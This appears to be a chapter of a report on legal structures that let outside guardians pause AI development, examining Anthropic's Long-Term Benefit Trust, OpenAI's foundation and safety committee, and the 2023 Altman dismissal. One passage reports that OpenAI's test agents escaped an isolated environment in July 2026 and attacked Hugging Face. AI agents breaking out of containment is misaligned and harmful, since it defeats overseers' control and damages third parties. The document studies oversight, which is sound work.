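Magnum changed the rules on who could be a director, so a ban on removing directors did not protect them. A guardian's charter should require the guardian's written consent for any amendment that affects its powers, membership or procedures, including amendments to bylaws and codes of conduct. In Delaware, the eligibility rules should be in the company's charter, because a share class automatically gets a vote only on charter amendments that harm it. The consent requirement makes early mistakes hard to fix. If the founders write a clumsy definition of a dangerous model, a stubborn guardian could keep it for decades, so a court should be able to approve a correction.

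MPower's rescue shows the danger of dilution. The other shareholders' stake was due to fall from 74.5 percent to 15 percent, and the two funds, which had already lent MPower money, also gained the right to appoint most of the board and veto a range of decisions. A golden share would not be diluted in this way, but a lender could still insist on terms that punished the developer for pausing. The developer should therefore need the guardian's consent to issue any share or sign any contract that lets someone else appoint directors or that penalises a pause. The drawback is delay when the company most needs money. MPower's lenders improved their offer one day before a deadline in its loan terms, and a guardian that needed two weeks to decide could have caused a default.

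**Waiver** is harder to prevent because the guardian takes part in it. The Reuters trustees gave the Thomson family an approval that they cannot withdraw while the family keeps control, and the directors of Times Newspapers supported ending their own role. A charter could limit each waiver to one named decision, require published reasons and make it expire after, say, ninety days. Permanent surrender would need a court's approval. The charter should also state that silence does not count as consent, since Unilever has argued that the Ben & Jerry's directors waived their objections when they accepted earlier bylaws. These rules would leave investors uncertain, because no approval would be final.

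A company can also leave the guardian's powers intact and **replace its members**. To guard against this, only the guardian's other members should be able to remove a colleague, for causes listed in advance, and new term limits should apply only to future members. But some members should be removed. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. A company with such a complaint should be able to take its evidence to an outside judge or arbitrator, who could suspend the member without letting the company choose the successor. The clause should also cover key employees. If the head of safety resigns, the guardian should be able to interview her and treat a resignation under pressure as a dismissal.

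**Withheld funding** can weaken a guardian without any change to its rights. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says Unilever demanded its first audit in 24 years after the lawsuit began, and held back most of the money due in May 2025 until the audit was over. Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). An endowment paid in advance is the best protection, but it ties up capital and leaves the company with little control over a wasteful guardian. If the founders cannot afford one, they could promise fixed annual payments, with an arbitrator to settle disputes within a month. Courts seem more willing to enforce such a promise than a vague grant of authority, since the only two Ben & Jerry's claims to survive in full concerned missed payments.

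The last danger is that the company ignores the guardian. The charter should let the guardian sue in its own name and on the company's behalf, and make the company pay its legal costs as they arise. As the Tata dispute showed, it should also suspend a contested release until a judge or arbitrator has ruled, because damages would be useless after a dangerous model had spread. In 2022 the Ben & Jerry's directors lost their request to freeze the sale because they could not prove irreparable harm. A charter can state in advance that releasing a model without the guardian's consent causes such harm, which would make an injunction easier to obtain, although a judge might not feel bound by it. A mistaken guardian could still hold back a safe product. Ending the automatic halt after thirty days, unless a judge extends it, would limit the delay.

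None of these clauses helps if the guardian does nothing. The charter or trust deed should therefore name a second enforcer with no stake in the company, perhaps a university or a safety research charity, and let it ask a court to make the guardian consider the evidence and publish a decision. The court should not make the decision itself, because the enforcer would then become a rival guardian. Even this narrow right would lead to lawsuits from an organisation with its own views on AI, and some investors would probably object to it more than to the veto.

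## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and what it could do to force a pause

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot order the company to stop training a model or cancel a release. It elects four of the company's seven directors, who can outvote the other three, so it could force a pause only through the people it had chosen. The trust can appoint directors, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation can, but unlike the foundation it has no claim on the profits that a pause would reduce. Anthropic's seven founders control most of the other shareholder votes and, with employees' support, can apparently overrule the trust.

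### Five classes of share

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public draft of its prospectus, describes five classes of common stock. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the division of seats and votes in the final version:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
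|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

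The founders control the three board seats that the trust does not fill, because the general vote decides those seats and the founders hold 50.1 percent of it. Anthropic can sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing that percentage, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

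Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, which makes them two of its largest outside investors. They could not vote against a pause because both hold Class N shares, but Google's financing agreements with Anthropic might give it other ways to object.

The trust's choice for one designated seat among its four needs an additional approval, which can go to a vote of the employees. Employees lose their Class E stock if they leave for a rival, so a competitor could not gain votes by hiring them.

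The trust has places for five trustees, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose new colleagues by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. The trust's own control therefore allows a senior executive to hear in advance who will join it. This gives her time to argue against an appointment, though she cannot veto it.

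### How the trust reached four seats

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it wanted directors to have the right incentives to balance profit against its public purpose when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. The number of directors the trust could elect grew in stages and was due to reach a majority by 2027. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026.

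The trust has not always filled its seats on the board. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, but Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the trust, resigned in May. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors appointed by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three others. If this account is right, the trust's appointees held an actual majority for only a few weeks between February and early October.

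The flotation changed how shareholders elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. Previously, investors with preferred shares elected one, and common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The general vote now decides all three seats, so the outside investors no longer have a seat reserved for them.

### A pause attempt from the first warning to the last instruction

Suppose a Claude model fails a test for dangerous capabilities with fifty days of training left, and the trustees want to stop the training.

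The trustees might not learn of a reason to pause in time to act on it. Under the charter in force before Anthropic went public, loops found, the company had to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Training a model isn't a transfer, and selling access to a model that stays on computers under Anthropic's control probably isn't one either. The trustees advise the board and senior managers, so they may hear about test results informally. The board's safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, could also be a good source. But directors normally have to keep board papers confidential, and the Tata dispute showed that a company and its guardian can fall out over what nominees may share.

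Once they know, the trustees can ask the chief executive to stop the run. He can refuse, because the prospectus expressly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions, which could refer to its influence through the directors or its say over changes to its own stock. The notice rights that loops describes give the trustees a warning but no right to refuse. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for deferring even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

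The trustees must then agree to act. If they decide by majority, as they do when choosing fellow trustees, and one of the five places is still empty, three of the four must support action, so two doubtful trustees could prevent it.

The quickest route is to persuade the directors the trust already has. If all four vote for a pause, they win four to three. This could take a day, with no removals and probably no lawsuit.

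If the directors disagree with the trustees, the trust has to replace those directors. The trust owns all the Class T stock, so it could remove them by signed consent on the same day unless the charter requires a shareholder meeting. Finding replacements is likely to take much longer, since the trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. A candidate would have to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies to stop its most important project, and expect to be sued for doing so. For this power to work within fifty days, the trustees would need a list of people who had already agreed to serve.

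A listed company must also normally disclose a director's departure within four business days. Customers, investors and rivals would know by the end of the week that something was wrong, even if nobody had yet stopped the training run.

### The empty seat and the casting vote

With only three trust directors on the board, a vote on the pause could end in a 3–3 tie. The charter in force before the company went public let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, a single vacancy among the trust's directors could remove the trust's majority and leave the decision to Dario Amodei.

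The chief executive's casting vote would make little difference to a tied motion to stop the training, which would fail anyway for lack of a majority. It would matter more if the company's rules required the board to approve each release. A tie would then normally keep the model off the market, but the casting vote would let him release it. A director who was sick or abstained could have the same effect as an empty seat.

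An empty seat on Anthropic's seven-seat board creates another problem. Under Delaware's default rule, a board meeting needs a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, so four directors must take part. Three trust directors could not hold a valid meeting if the other three directors stayed away, but four could.

This makes the designated seat unusually important. Suppose all four trust directors oppose a pause and the trust removes them. It can fill three of the seats with people who favour a pause, but its choice for the fourth needs the extra approval. Until that comes, the board is split three to three. If the trust instead leaves the designated director in place, that person has the deciding vote. Either way, the trustees cannot secure a majority without somebody else's agreement, possibly the employees'. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most workforces do, but many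 of them presumably own shares that a pause would make less valuable.

The check is reasonable, because without it three trustees could take over in an afternoon a company worth more than a trillion dollars. But it could have applied only to appointments made in normal times, with a temporary director allowed to sit during a safety emergency. A drafter who copied the check without that exception would give employees a say over whether the guardian could act at all.

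### Contesting the order and carrying it out

The founders could not vote the new directors out, because Class F votes do not count in elections for the trust's seats. If an ousted director challenged the removal in court, the judge could tell the board to avoid unusual steps until the case was decided. Lawyers for the company and the trust would then dispute whether the unusual step was halting a large training run, as the company would argue, or finishing it. If the judge agreed with the company, the model could be complete before the trust won its case.

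A shareholder lawsuit over the lost profits would probably fail, as the one against MPower's directors did, but the threat of one might still influence a director who had joined the board only that week. Anthropic or its long-standing shareholders would probably also ask whether the trustees had followed the trust agreement's procedures.

If the new board survives all this and votes to stop, its order goes to Dario Amodei. If he refuses, the board can dismiss him as chief executive, which would also end the casting vote that comes with the job. It cannot remove him as a director, because the founders control his seat. The board would then need a successor whom the engineers would obey. If most of the staff threatened to leave with him, the directors would be under great pressure to reinstate him, as OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman within days of firing him in November 2023.

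The trust might stop the run on the Monday if its four directors agreed with it and the chief executive complied. If it had to replace those directors, that would probably take more than two or three weeks. A lawsuit or a dispute over the designated seat could easily last longer than the remaining fifty days of training.

### Overruling or abolishing the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the size of this majority, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power over investors.

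AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later quoted an 85 percent figure from an earlier version of the charter. This was a percentage of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. A separate route combined majorities of different kinds of preferred stock, including 75 percent of most of it. But AI Lab Watch thought it would be "odd and misleading" if this was the failsafe Anthropic had described, and suggested the real one might be in the trust agreement.

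That suggestion fits what loops found in the charter of September 2026, which allows Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. On this reading, the charter did not let shareholders override the trust, and any power to do so had to come from the trust agreement. The 85 percent figure therefore should not be quoted as the current rule for abolishing the trust.

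The public offering seems to have given the founders and employees the decisive role. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker reports Frazier's view that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties. These accounts are compatible, because the founders' share and the employees' stock are separate classes, and thousands of employees might be hard to win over.

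Outside investors appear to have lost influence. Even if the old 85 percent threshold still applied to the general vote, they could not reach it without the founders, who would themselves need about 70 percent of the Class A votes to do so. This protects the trust well against a hostile fund or an impatient investor such as Amazon. It protects the trust much less in the situation that matters most for a pause, when the trustees want to stop something that the founders and most of the staff want to finish.

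Anthropic has also planned for a time without Class T stock. The Reuters report quotes the company's aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change" and says the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would allow a pause, but they would not give anyone outside the company the power to choose directors who wanted one.

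### The scaling policy and pausing alone

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published set of rules for testing models and strengthening safeguards as the models become more dangerous. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trustees, who can object to a change but cannot block it.

The first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. It argued that a careful developer which stopped while others continued might leave the frontier to less careful ones. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, which he reads as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but making any wider slowdown depend on the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it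 would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its AI research.

This makes a pause harder for the trust to justify. Under the old policy, a trustee could have shown the directors a failed test and a written promise, and asked them to keep the promise. Now the trustee would have to persuade them that the danger outweighed the disadvantages of falling behind, which is much more debatable. The four trust directors could vote to restore the old promise, and doing so before any emergency would probably be the most useful thing the trust could do with its majority. The vote would also test whether that majority is willing to disagree with the founders.

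### What the trust has done so far

The trust's known actions are mostly appointments and advice. It has elected directors and chosen its own new members. The new members include Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who followed in October. The trust also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its progress towards its mission.

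The trust reportedly advised the company on the limited release of Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. This is the closest the trust is known to have come to a safety intervention, and it suggests that managers consult the trustees on at least some important releases. But Anthropic's managers also had their own reasons to limit the release, so the episode is only weak evidence of what would happen if the trust's advice went against their wishes.

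The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced the company to delay a model. It has had the right to elect a majority of the board for less than a year, so it is too early to call its powers dormant. Private pressure may also have worked without becoming public, as it might at a Danish foundation. Outsiders could judge this better if the trust published its advice on each major release, along with the company's response, once the security risk had passed.

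### The case for the trust, and its critics

Morley and colleagues present the trust as a supplement to the public benefit corporation that makes a majority of the directors answerable to people with no money at stake. The trust covers every decision the board can make, including any that a 2023 list of reserved matters might have missed. One example is using models internally to build their successors, which has since become central to Anthropic's plans.

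The indirect method also has practical advantages. A small group of part-time trustees would struggle to approve every training run, while directors can question managers throughout the year. The override protects the company from trustees who become reckless or fall under someone else's influence. With a technology this powerful, a group of three or four people that no one can remove could itself be dangerous.

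The critics' strongest answer is that the trust is too weak when it disagrees with the people running the company. The founders chose the first trustees, control the other three board seats and employ the people whose votes could decide a dispute. Frazier calls reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", although he considers the trust one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance. The designers could fairly reply that every legal structure needs people of good character. But a written veto would require less of the trustees, because they could withhold consent without first finding new directors and winning a boardroom vote.

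The complaint about the trust's secrecy has weakened. In early October loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and two weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. On 26 October the company filed its trust and founder agreements with the prospectus, as Rijo's list of the exhibits shows. Investors and critics can now argue about the terms, but they still cannot see what the trustees ask the company or how often the company ignores their answers.

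Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust is a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Anthropic's own descriptions partly support him. The company says it chooses trustees for expertise in a wide range of areas, including AI safety, and that they advise on how to maximise the benefits of AI as well as how to reduce its risks. People with broad experience may be better at resisting a determined chief executive than specialists who have never run anything. But the trust's purpose has the same defect as the Reuters principles, because it does not settle which aim comes first. A trustee who believed that delaying a model would slow medical research and lead to more deaths could oppose a pause and be just as faithful to the mission as a colleague who wanted one.

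Once most of the founders have left and their Class F share has ended, the trust will face ordinary shareholders instead of a block that always wins the general vote, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company. But the board will then also divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, and the trust may need cause to remove its directors. If it does, the trust could have its greatest formal power and still have to wait one or two annual elections for a board willing to stop a model.

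## OpenAI's foundation and the committee that can halt a release

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can order the company to hold back a model without first replacing any directors, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested delays twice. However, the committee's authority over training is uncertain, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used a much bigger power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

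### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A simple majority could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The six directors were Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

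On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, but on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, who had held the job for two days and wanted Altman to return. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.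 Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

Employees had financial reasons to sign, as well as loyalty to Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft had also offered them jobs, which made their threat to leave easier to carry out.

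This pressure had no legal force, and the directors could have refused to give in. Toner reportedly told executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the law, but Microsoft was ready to hire the staff and already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so the work would probably have continued at a company with no such mission.

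Staff have much less to accept when a guardian delays one model than when it removes their leader, which is a good argument for a narrow veto. But a delay could still cost employees money. OpenAI's finance chief has told them the company will list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and halting a model shortly before then could reduce the value of everyone's stock.

### What the directors knew

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Stokel-Walker writes that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary also criticised them for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

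If this finding is right, the episode tested a guardian's control over a company, not a safety veto. But trust and safety are hard to separate in Toner's account. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety, they can't judge when to stop a model.

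More evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Murati. Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter, so by Monday the directors had lost the public support of their two main sources.

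At the trial in May 2026, jurors heard from a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Piedmont Exedra reported that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, and he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict addressed Musk's claims, so it does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023.

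### The 2025 restructuring

The dismissal and its reversal set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who, unlike ordinary citizens, can enforce a charity's purpose, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

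The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Its percentage may have fallen since then. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calculates that if the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 all came from new shares, the foundation would own 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion.

The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and does not depend on its percentage stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the foundation "sole power" to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds that stock. The foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole". Other shareholders might therefore be able to remove directors too, though the foundation would still choose the replacements.

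The company needs the foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other stock that can vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

These reserved matters protect the foundation's control, and none of them refers to AI models. The foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a cut in the stock's rights, but the memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop either one.

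In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way. The stake is also large enough to create the usual conflict of interest for a foundation owner, since halting a release could reduce the value of the foundation's own assets. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper. By comparison, in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

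The agreements address this conflict by requiring the company's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Directors of other public benefit corporations, including Anthropic, have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general count every decision by the foundation's safety committee as a safety and security issue, so a director cannot oppose a halt because it would cost too much. A director could still argue, as at Anthropic, that the mission itself favours release.

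### What the committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce risks by measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Managers therefore cannot avoid the committee by loosening those thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model. The committee could still stop such a release.

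The committee's remit extends beyond catastrophes. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, gives the example of a chatbot whose poor design harms people's mental health.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or internal use. The memorandum lets the committee oversee safety "with respect to model development and deployment", and provides for a contract that would give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Training is part of development, so the committee could argue that a dangerous training run needs its approval.

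OpenAI could reasonably reply that the committee oversees "processes and practices", which may not include individual training runs. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" also suggests that halting a release is the most severe measure available. And the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, when the committee may have approved only releases. The contract or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers might settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither. The committee probably has a right to object to a training run, but it would be unwise to rely on that right in an emergency.

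OpenAI's most serious known safety incident happened during testing, before any release. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It then took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

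A veto over releases could not have prevented this. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but there is no public record of whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

### Directors on both boards

In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

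Kolter was the exception because the agreements require the committee's chair to serve only on the foundation's board. They still let him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever those directors receive, plus any extra information they get on safety. This arrangement is stronger than the observer's seat that Novo Nordisk's foundation used because it includes a right to documents.

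The agreements gave the foundation a year to find a second director who would stay off the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI testing. It also put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" director, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025, but nobody seems to have objected.

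In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he lists slowing development among the things developers can do. Readers questioned whether he would speak out if the committee failed, because he had not publicly disclosed that he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He answered with a detailed account of what had happened and said he owned no OpenAI shares.

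Altman was still on the committee when Kolter joined in 2024, according to OpenAI. The Decoder reported that the company later made the committee independent, with four members: Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. If those four remain, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five sit on the company's board. In a majority vote, Christiano and Kolter would need one of the other three to vote with them to halt a release.

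The committee would need wider support if the company ignored the halt. The foundation would then have to enforce its contract or replace the company's directors, and its full board would presumably decide which. If nobody else has joined or left, that board has eleven members, so a majority is six, and at least four of those six would also sit on the company's board. The foundation's board might also replace the committee's members. The memorandum requires notice to the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but does not mention changes to its membership.

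The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The foundation does, however, have a right to use the company's staff and technology for free, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, so the committee could probably get its own technical staff if the board supported it.

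### Who decides on an ordinary release

OpenAI tests its models for severe risks under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene after that decision.

The framework applies earlier in a model's development than the committee's explicit power to halt a release. It covers models used inside the company and says OpenAI should stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain areas. But Not For Private Gain notes that in May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with state and European rules. Violating the newer document can bring penalties in California, but it omits the promise to stop development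 and applies mainly to models that outsiders use.

OpenAI has slowed development several times under its own rules. On 7 August it said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level, and two days later it announced the release, with stronger protections against misuse, in its *Safety overview* (2026).

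Critics say the company improvised its safeguards for Astra because the framework did not yet specify any for a model at the critical level. Even so, a leading developer stopped some of its training for two weeks and then released its most capable model. This weakens the argument that any pause would be ruinous, but it is poor evidence about a six-month pause.

Later that month OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice. The committee may have encouraged it, but there is no public evidence of that.

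### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that he had met no pushback. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been known to impose its values on the business.

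These seem to be the first known cases of a guardian body formally delaying a leading developer's models, but Kolter did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. The committee is not known to have blocked a model that Altman was determined to release.

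Without the lawsuit, outsiders might never have learned of the two delays. They cannot tell whether a model is three weeks late because of the committee or because of a software fault. California's attorney general can learn more, since foundation directors must be available to meet his office twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, but those meetings are private. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for this report to list each time the committee has delayed a model or required safeguards, which the agreements do not require.

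Since November 2026 OpenAI has also let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The evaluators might reveal that a released model was dangerous, and people could then ask why the committee had allowed the release. The evaluators are less likely to learn what the committee said in private.

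Employees are probably the people most likely to reveal that the company had ignored a halt, and the committee also needs them to report problems. Their position may have weakened. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, although the company says the team still exists. In October three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns openly and to work with outside experts. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation that the committee was supposed to oversee.

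## Choosing trustees and equipping them to judge

A founder who gives trustees strong powers still has to find people willing to use them, decide how long those people serve and which other interests they may keep, and make sure they see the evidence in time to act on it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its members work part-time and learn about models mostly from the company they oversee. Anthropic's trust can replace a majority of the board, but one of the trust's five seats was empty when the company went public.

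### Who should choose

The Scott Trust, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose most of their own new members. This keeps investors and politicians out, and people who care about a purpose are well placed to recognise others who do. It also lets a majority make itself permanent, because three allies on a body of five can fill every vacancy with a friend and nobody outside can stop them. Capture by the company is usually more gradual. Trustees approach people they already know, managers suggest names, and after some years all the trustees may find the managers' arguments natural. The Tata trustees split into camps despite choosing their own members, and one camp declined to renew a trustee from the other.

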